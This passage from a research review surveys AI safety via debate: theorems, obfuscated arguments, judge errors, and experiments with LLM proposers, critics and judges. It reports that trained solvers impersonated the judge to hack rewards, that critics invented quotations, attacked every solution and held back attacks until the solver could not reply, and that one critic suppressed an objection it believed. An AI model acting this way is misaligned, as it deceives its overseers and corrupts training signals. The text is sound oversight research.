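where *H* is a polynomial-time program. In words, there is a first move such that, for every second move, there is a third move, and so on, after which *H* accepts. Let the debater arguing for "yes" choose the odd-numbered moves and the opponent the even-numbered ones, with *H* as the judge. If the statement is true, the "yes" side always has a winning move. If it is false, the "no" side does.

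The theorem allows a different judge for each problem, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It doesn't guarantee that any particular person would be a suitable judge.

### Counting the primes up to 1,024

There are 172 prime numbers from 1 to 1,024. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are 173. The debaters can settle this by a method that Irving and colleagues describe for much larger ranges:

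1. The dishonest debater splits the range in half and gives a count for each half.
2. The judge confirms that the two counts add up to the original claim.
3. The honest debater names a half whose count is false.
4. The debaters repeat these steps on that half until only one number remains.
5. The judge tests whether that number is prime.

In the table below, the dishonest debater has placed the error at 1,007, which looks prime but equals 19 × 53. The first split gives 97 primes up to 512, which is correct, and 76 from 513 to 1,024, which is one too many.

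| Halvings | Disputed range | Actual primes | Claimed primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 172 | 173 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | 769–1,024 | 37 | 38 |
| 3 | 897–1,024 | 18 | 19 |
| 4 | 961–1,024 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 993–1,024 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 993–1,008 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1,001–1,008 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1,005–1,008 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1,007–1,008 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,007 | 0 | 1 |

The judge tests 1,007, finds that it isn't prime, and rules against the claim of 173. The judge has done ten additions and one test, instead of the 1,024 tests needed to check the whole range. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 10³⁰, would need 100 halvings.

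The dishonest debater can't hide the error by splitting the count differently. If the total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong. If the debater overstates one half by five and understates the other by four, both are wrong and the honest debater can choose either. A debater who claims 172 and gives true counts throughout can't be caught in an error, because whichever parts the opponent chooses, the final count will be correct.

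One check can therefore replace checking the whole argument if an opponent who knows the error's location chooses what to check. A judge who picked a number at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing 1,007.

The judge needs checkable evidence only at the last step. The judge never has to trust either side's counts, but must be able to test 1,007. Otherwise, the debaters would have reduced a dispute about 1,024 numbers to one about a single hidden fact, and the judge would still be at chance, by the proof about the hidden coin.

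The same narrowing can work outside mathematics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function gives a wrong result, and the first AI traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, which relies on a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

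### What the guarantee needs

The debaters decide which step will be the last, so the judge must be right about that step, not just about most steps like it.

The claim must also split into parts that together settle whether it is true. A count can be split this way perfectly, but a claim about a story's overall tone can't.

Finally, the honest debater must find the false part every time. If the dishonest debater has made only one error, choosing the wrong half even once means the error can't be found. An honest debater who picks the right half 99% of the time would reach 1,007 in 90% of debates, but one who picks it 90% of the time would get there in only 35%.

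Any computer can make these choices for the primes up to 1,024. The choices soon become impractical for larger numbers, since the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes of up to *n* binary digits takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack.

### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often defend a false answer with an obfuscated argument, one whose error neither side can locate.

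Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and cryptography relies on the lack of an efficient way to find them. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, then splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but if they could always tell which one, they could find a factor by repeatedly halving the search range.

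If the honest debater offers a proof that the primality test works, the dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Each side then accuses the other of an error it can't locate. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors. They worry more about arguments where the difference in difficulty is less obvious.

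They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither side can settle. The debater then asserts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether *A* is true. The debater defends "*A*" in the same way with another uncertain statement, *B*, asserting "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*", and also defends "if *A*, then *F*" this way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. The honest debater can only say that each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

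The problem emerged in experiments where people debated physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a short critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but probably not answer the harder questions themselves.

Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to stop simpler tricks. Debaters had to state explicit claims, and opponents could cross-examine them about what the claims meant. With AI debaters, the opponent would question a saved copy of the model that made the claim. The copy would not know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to, so it could not adjust the claim's meaning to fit. Cross-examination exposes a debater who keeps changing position, but it doesn't help debaters find an error that neither side knows how to locate.

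As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence was example arguments, not win rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments may be as long as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments, and less than half of each already contains about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim is whether its probability is about 100% or 96%, but such differences add up over many claims. An argument that needs 60 independent claims to hold is 94% likely to be sound if each claim has a probability of 99.9%, and only 9% likely if each has a probability of 96%. The honest side often needs judges to be 99% sure of individual steps,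 which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

Random checks help only when an argument contains many errors or is short. If 10% of a long argument's steps are wrong, a judge who checks 44 steps at random has a 99% chance of finding an error. If only one step of a 1,024-step argument is wrong, the judge needs to check 1,014 steps for the same chance.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if honest debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only on problems in a class called MA. For these problems, a debater could write out a complete proof of manageable length, and a fast checker, possibly using random numbers, could verify it. PSPACE includes problems whose arguments are far too long for anyone to write down.

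### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the debaters to be able to produce the whole argument. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

In their model, the debaters carry out a long calculation that sometimes depends on human judgement, such as whether a sentence in a contract is clear. A computer program runs the debate and consults a person only about the few points it needs to settle, but the debaters must predict what a person would say at every step.

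The simplest theorem concerns explicit instructions and human judgements that never vary. If the calculation takes *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory, then up to constant factors:

- the honest debater needs *T* log *T* steps
- the judging program needs *S* log *T* steps
- the number of human judgements is constant, however large *T* is

For a million-step calculation, log₂ *T* is about 20, so the honest debater does on the order of 20 million steps. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The opponent can't gain by hiding an error, because the honest debater can run the same instructions and compare the results.

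Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgements that vary at random, which the halving method for simulations could not handle. They also formalize the main theorem for this case in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. In this version, the honest side must win with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the remaining risk of a wrong outcome. Another extension lets the debaters propose their own solution and argue for it.

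These protocols use two debaters because the best-known results about checking a single powerful prover don't hold when the calculation consults a black box, such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since introduced efficient single-prover protocols for such calculations, so an opponent may not always be necessary.

Doubly-efficient debate saves the judge's time but not the debaters'. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. If the AI knows that the code works but can't write such an explanation, the theorem doesn't apply.

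### Finding fault with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, is meant to keep debates short, as the halving method does, without requiring an honest critic to locate every error. One AI, the prover, answers the question and splits it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
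2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of answers to the smaller claims. The prover gains if these imply that it was right about the earlier probability, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats for *d* levels.
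5. At the last level, the prover's gain or loss depends on a human judgement.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into two, and neither side can tell which is false. The estimator can be certain that one of them is false while giving each a 50% chance of being false. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, which requires knowing which claim is false. If the prover keeps splitting the claim in this way, the estimator's errors, and the prover's possible gains from them, become very small. An error that neither side can find therefore helps the estimator, whereas in the original form of debate it helped the liar.

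This also lets a dishonest estimator attack true arguments by casting a little doubt on many claims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Critics would need to overturn 10 of the 40 to produce a tie. Choosing the 10 at random keeps each study's chance of being overturned as low as possible, at one in four, so ρ is 4. A 2% doubt about each study therefore creates at most an 8% doubt about the majority. A proof with 60 essential steps has a ρ of 60, and a 2% doubt about each step could make the proof certain to fail if no two errors ever occurred together.

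The main theorem has two parts:

- If the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. If each condition fails for at most a share γ of questions, this holds for at least 1 − 2γ of them.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to *a*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *a* is how often the prover's answers are correct and η is as small as the designer wants. This part doesn't require stability.

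In the second part, the estimator may need more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows with *q*2^(3*q*)*d*²/η² and the length of the question.

Together these imply that a prover earns most by answering correctly. A second theorem covers an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. It requires that the prover can answer the smaller claims and that the argument is stable. If each condition fails on at most a share ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, the prover is right on more than 1 − 5ε of them. These conditions can be demanding. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each to hold on all but about one question in 205,000.

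The rewards also shrink quickly with depth, so training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal at depth *d*. Counting primes by halving has a ρ of 2 because both halves must be right. Ten levels therefore require about 1,024 debates, as many as if a critic chose halves at random. Stability reduces the number of debates needed when a conclusion can hold despite some errors. If each claim depends on a majority of three smaller ones, ρ is still 2, and ten levels need about 1,024 debates, compared with 59,049 for random choices.

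The factor 2^(3*q*) also limits how many parts the prover can split a claim into, because it is already about a billion for ten parts. The prover could not present all 60 drug studies at one level and would have to group them, which might make the argument less stable.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-trained critic.

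A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition of stability uses each claim's overall probability instead of its conditional probability, the chance that it is true given other claims. The protocol still rejects some true answers because it can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of true but unstable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical claims separately with computer-checked proofs.

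### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate a judge needs to read. Its "debate query complexity" is the fewest bits (binary digits) of the question and transcript that the judge can inspect and still be sure of the right answer.

Suppose a circuit made of *s* simple logic gates can compute the answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge needs log₂ *s* bits to read which gate it is, one bit for its output and two for its inputs, so

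debate query complexity ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

A circuit with about a million gates (2²⁰) would produce a transcript of more than a million bits, of which the judge would read 23.

More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can decide a problem by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log *n*, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each input length *n*. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if every input bit can affect the answer. Choosing the bits at random saves at most about three.

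The paper's example of around 20 bits for a million-bit input matches this minimum, but the general upper bound can be several times larger. If the circuit needed *n*³ gates, for instance, the bound would be 63 bits for the same input size.

A step can be hard to judge even if it involves only a few bits. In the circuit, the last step is looking up three bits in a table of four rows. In a debate about a contract, the last step might be deciding whether a clause is fair, a single yes-or-no question that may be as hard as the original dispute. The measure also assumes that the judge can read any bit of the input correctly, but the judge can't read the one bit that gives the result of the hidden coin flip.

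The result doesn't reduce the debaters' work either. One debater must write down every gate's output, and the other must find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open whether the judge's work can be reduced as much when that power is limited.

### When the judge is wrong about the last step

These theorems show that debate can reproduce the result of a long process that consults human judgement, but not that the result is right. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) treats it as a separate assumption that the whole process would be safe if someone carried it out with real human answers. The process must therefore tolerate both random mistakes and systematic ones, which people repeat whenever they see the same question.

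Random mistakes by the judge are easier to handle than consistent ones. If a judge gives the wrong answer about 1,007 in 10% of attempts, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the judge always takes 1,007 for a prime, repeating the question doesn't help. The dishonest debater can claim there are 173 primes, name 1,007 as the extra one and win, even though the honest debater makes every choice correctly.

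Rare systematic errors can therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose each number up to 1,024 has an independent 0.5% chance that the judge always gets it wrong. The judge would be right about 99.5% of randomly chosen numbers, but there is a 99.4% chance that the judge gets at least one number wrong. A debater who knew which one could steer the dispute to that number, claiming that there are 173 primes if the judge mistakes it for a prime, or 171 if the judge fails to recognize it as one.

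*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for judge error in its guarantees for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. For each round, it uses one limit on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one round at most 30% of the time and five independent rounds at most about 0.24% of the time. The five-round limit doesn't hold if the person makes the same mistake in every round, because the rounds are then not independent.

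Real judges seem to have weaknesses that debaters could learn to exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used extra length, professional-sounding jargon, fallacies, or repeated appeals to information the judge had already seen. These tactics moved verdicts toward the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

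Liu and colleagues gave the tactics to the correct side as often as to the incorrect one, so the shift measures persuasion rather than an advantage for lying. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. They also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the side using the tactics and none away from it, so the tactics' average effect without this selection may be smaller.

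Judges may also err mostly by accepting wrong answers. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which included critics on code problems, these errors made up at least 70% of the judges' mistakes in 14 of 20 conditions.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes relying on the judge less often. In its mathematical model, every debate ends in a disagreement, which a weak judge can settle only slightly better than by guessing. Two advisers who are free to agree can do better if they usually converge on the truth, because the judge then doesn't have to choose between them. However, they could also agree on the same mistake.

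### Facts an AI has learned

The theorems treat an AI's advantage over people mainly as one of computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that the AI has learned and people haven't. They doubt that any AI will efficiently solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE problems. When a system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does by predicting protein shapes, they think it has probably learned which cases occur in nature.

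This may limit where the theorems apply, but it doesn't refute them. A model could predict a protein's shape correctly without any chain of reasoning that a person could check. Splitting the prediction into smaller claims would then give the judge nothing easier to verify. A laboratory measurement could test the prediction, but the judge would be relying on the measurement rather than the debate's structure. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano similarly distinguished knowledge from step-by-step reasoning, which debate can examine, from knowledge gained by generalizing over data.

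Lechner and colleagues also ask how debaters would learn the right answers. Earlier theory mostly assumes that debaters already know how the judge will decide, but in this model they know only a set of possible judging rules. They face one question after another, propose an answer to each, and see the judge's verdict on the debate but never the correct answer. The fewer wrong answers they propose, the better they do. If the debaters cooperate and the judge always applies the true rule, the best guarantee any non-random strategy can give is at most *d* mistakes, where *d* depends on the set of possible rules.

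If the judge's verdict can be wrong in *k* rounds, then for some sets of rules every strategy makes on the order of *kd* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any set of rules with a finite *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers but some of them are wrong, the comparable bound is *k* plus terms that grow more slowly. With *k* = 100 and *d* = 10, that is roughly 140 mistakes for ordinary learning and 1,000 for debate, ignoring constant factors. A judge's error spoils one debate in the halving example, but in this model it can also mislead the debaters about later questions.

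Lechner and colleagues find that opposition can slow learning too. In one constructed example, opposing debaters can propose wrong answers in half of all rounds, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. The example depends on judging each debater only by its worst case. On some questions, the proposer loses half its debates whatever it does, so a proposer that needlessly fails half the time on an easier question still counts as optimal. Cooperation in this model also means that both debaters want to find the truth, an assumption that adversarial debate is designed to avoid.

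## Weaker models judging stronger ones on problems both can see

When the judge can see the whole problem, the debaters have no hidden passage to quote, but they can still offer a check that the judge wouldn't have thought of, such as an input that makes a program fail. Finding that input may take skill, but once the judge has it, tracing the program's steps is mostly a matter of care. Elasky and colleagues tested whether such checks help a judge weaker than the debaters.

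### A critic that may agree

In this debate format, one copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees and why. Both then make two more speeches and may not change sides. A weaker model decides whether the solution is correct.

The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. The judge could trace a program by hand but could not run it.

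Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, and with a judge that saw only the problem and the solution.

Nobody assigns the critic a side, so the study measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones and provides little evidence about how often a determined liar would win. One reader objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accept that the format isn't adversarial and plan to train models on both this version and the zero-sum one.

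### Scoring the judge with macro-F1

Most of the proposers' solutions were correct, so a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. To avoid rewarding this, the study uses macro-F1. For each class of answer, correct or incorrect,

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *m*),

where *c* is the number of answers in that class that the judge labels properly and *m* is the judge's total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

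Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 has an F1 of 140/170 = 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. Another judge accepts 56 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 14 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its F1 scores are 0.79 and 0.48, for a macro-F1 of 0.64. Both judges are 70% accurate, but only the second can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at all.

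| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Judge sees only the solution | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
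| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings. It made no significant difference on the other two, though the study could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points there. On the first three, debate also clearly beat the judge that saw only the solution. In the 2024 tests with nine tasks, debate had mostly failed to do that on problems the judge could see.

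Part of the Qwen gain came from the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and look for a failing case. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose to 0.774 and the debate score barely changed, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more reliable, and it forms the low end of the 7 to 16 point range they report.

The choice of metric matters less. A judge that is only guessing can raise its macro-F1 by giving each verdict more equally often. For the Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues calculated that guessing at the judges' actual acceptance rates would have produced a gap of about 1 point. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three pairings.

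### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted incorrect solutions. As a share of all verdicts, these mistakes fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points across the three pairings. For the larger Qwen models, they fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. About 26% of the proposer's solutions in that pairing were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong ones after consultancy and 33% after debate. Training would reward each of these mistakes, so they are probably more harmful than rejecting some good answers.

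When Opus 4.5 judged the puzzles without the proposer's explanation or the critic's review, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all solutions and wrongly accepted 16.0%. Hearing the proposer's explanation cut wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful acceptances to 27.7%. A good explanation helps the judge recognize a correct rule, but also makes an incorrect one easier to believe. Debate, which adds the critic's review, lowered wrongful acceptances to 18.5% and wrongful rejections to 0.8%.

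Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. On the three successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution and this message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On code, adding a second consultant made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. At least on code, then, the gain came from having a critic examine the proposer's solution rather than from more argument.

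### Checking a claim or taking it as testimony

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for this kind of debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's opinion as a claim to check. A judge that treats it as testimony just summarizes what each side said and decides whom to believe.

The critics' scores in the table below are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong opinions. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

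| Debater and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge sees only the solution | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

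Both conditions hold for the three successful pairings and fail for the other two. The gpt-oss judge checked much less once it had a critic, and that critic was no better than the judge.

Another test supports the first condition. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge on the same transcripts, consultancy improved from 0.692 to 0.805 and debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3 because the larger judge could find most of the errors on its own.

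The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions fail on the same two pairings, so the study can't show whether a judge that doesn't check would still benefit from a better critic. Only one model, Claude Opus, labeled what counted as checking, and nobody has compared its labels with a person's. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings support a hypothesis but don't establish a law.

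Elasky and colleagues' June 2026 update casts more doubt on how much the judges check. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of a given class of answers it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge was probably mostly "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify the solution itself. But critics may also tend to go wrong on harder problems, which would lower the judge's recall even if it checked everything.

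A judge that just copied a better critic would become more accurate, but it would lose that benefit once the critic had a reason to mislead it. The difference between checking and copying therefore matters more for a trained or dishonest critic than these results can show.

### Three debates in full

The appendix prints three debates in full, and the paper's short summaries don't match them very well. In the first, the task is to build a tree (a branching structure of *n* connected points) whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. A point's subtree includes the point itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejects only totals below *n*.

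The summary credits the critic with exposing this error, but in the full transcript the critic agrees with the proposer throughout. While preparing its first speech, the critic works out that the smallest total is 2*n* − 1 and that the program may fail. It then recalls its instruction not to change position, which was meant to stop debaters from evading objections, so it withholds its own objection and defends the program.

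The judge found the error by tracing the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program answered "Yes" and produced a tree whose subtrees have sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. The judge therefore ruled against both the proposer and the critic. The critic may have helped by accident, because its opening review included a faulty trace of a similar case (*n* = 2 and *s* = 2) that the judge criticized in its verdict.

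The second debate, about an ARC puzzle, comes closer to the intended process. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into two corners of the output, but then dropped the objection and agreed with the solution. The judge, Opus 4.5, returned to the objection, compared the training examples, and concluded that each contained the input in only one place. It rejected the solution, which was wrong in 165 of its 400 cells.

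The third debate shows the gpt-oss judge relying on testimony. The problem is to find how many grid points someone must block to separate all points within distance *n* of the center from those outside. The proposer's program outputs four times the smallest power of two that is at least *n*. This matches the problem's three examples, where the answers for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 16.

The critic correctly called the program wrong but gave a false reason, claiming that it printed 4*n*. In its last speech, the critic also endorsed the proposer's formula. The judge saw that the critic had misdescribed the code, then made a table of its own checks. For *n* = 10, the table lists both the program's output and the expected answer as 64, although blocking 56 points is enough. The judge had taken the expected answer from the formula it was supposed to be testing, and it accepted the program with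 99% confidence.

According to the summary of this debate, the critic found a valid counterexample at *n* = 0 and the judge invented a line of code to dismiss it. But the code in the transcript contains that line and handles *n* = 0 correctly. No critic in the three debates raises a valid objection, stands by it and has it confirmed by the judge. The averages across hundreds of problems are better evidence that critics help, but these transcripts don't make clear how.

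### How far to trust agreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the July 2026 proposal to let advisers agree, assumes that they will usually converge on the truth. The critics' record gives a rough idea of how safe that assumption is with current methods. When critics agreed with the proposer, the solution was wrong 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the pairing. When critics disagreed, they were right 83% to 97% of the time in four of the pairings and 67% of the time with the smaller Qwen models.

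For most of these critics, an objection was therefore better evidence than agreement. This may be because the critic was a copy of the proposer and tended to miss the same errors. In the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong solution, it had usually accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. The judges also came from the same model families as the critics. Elasky and colleagues plan to test whether a judge from another family would catch different errors.

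### Adding mathematics

The June update adds competition mathematics for three of the pairings, bringing the total to eight combinations of models and task. Debate beat consultancy on five of them. In mathematics, debate raised macro-F1 from 0.535 to 0.690 for the larger Qwen models and from 0.682 to 0.746 for gpt-oss, but produced no significant gain for the smaller Qwen models.

Consultancy was an especially weak baseline here, because the proposer's defense lowered judges' scores. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, slightly better than after a debate. The larger Qwen judge scored 0.641 with only the solution. Debate improved on that score by about 5 points, compared with about 15 over consultancy. Of the eight combinations, only the original three and this one show debate clearly ahead of a judge working alone.

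In mathematics, a judge's verdict can be right even though nobody has verified the reasoning. The benchmark compares only final answers, and in one pilot debate a critic approved a correct answer without checking the main step of the argument.

### Training critics to win

The critics described so far had no training in debate. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to play both the solver and an opposing critic, without using the correct answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and could solve 66.7% of the test problems alone. It voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This gave the critic a reason to attack every solution.

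Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic limited to 50 to 150 words, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
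|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

This judge could follow a solution step by step, and the critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. But the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. After finding a flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the advantage of having a critic point it out.

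Kenton and colleagues also tested a judge that could check very little, because they turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to under fifty words. The critic then mainly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised the judge's accuracy to nearly what the normal judge had achieved without a reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' results. Rebuttal may matter most when the judge can't detect a false objection on its own.

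Another result suggests that finding the truth is easier than conveying it. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its verdict.

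Training did favor honesty in one respect. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions scored higher. This also happened without a critic, so the judge favored correct solutions to some extent even without debate.

### When better answers come with worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, ran a similar experiment with a much weaker judge. The debaters were Qwen3-30B models, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them could see the problems, which came from the harder levels of a standard set of competition questions. The solver's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than when correct answers supplied the reward.

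The judge became less reliable during the same training. In the version with a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and its accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, for example as "not sufficient as a proof". Sometimes it first called the solution correct and attacked it only in its last speech, when the solver could no longer answer.

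The solver could improve while the judge got worse because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem, which can work as long as correct attempts score higher than incorrect ones on average. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the others. Its verdicts are right only half the time, too rarely to rely on, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as an incorrect one.

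Wells and colleagues present these results as an illustration. The plots come from one random seed, and the team spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the different kinds of training gave similar results, because that judge could classify nearly all the solutions correctly from the start.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used best-of-*N* sampling, as Khan and colleagues did, instead of retraining the models. On programming, puzzles and formal proofs, optimizing both the proposer and the critic was no better, within the margin of error, than optimizing the proposer against a fixed critic. More rounds did reduce overfitting to the judge. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed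 critics did no better than no critic. The results might differ because training, unlike sampling, can teach a solver new ways to get past a fixed critic.

### When greater ability is enough

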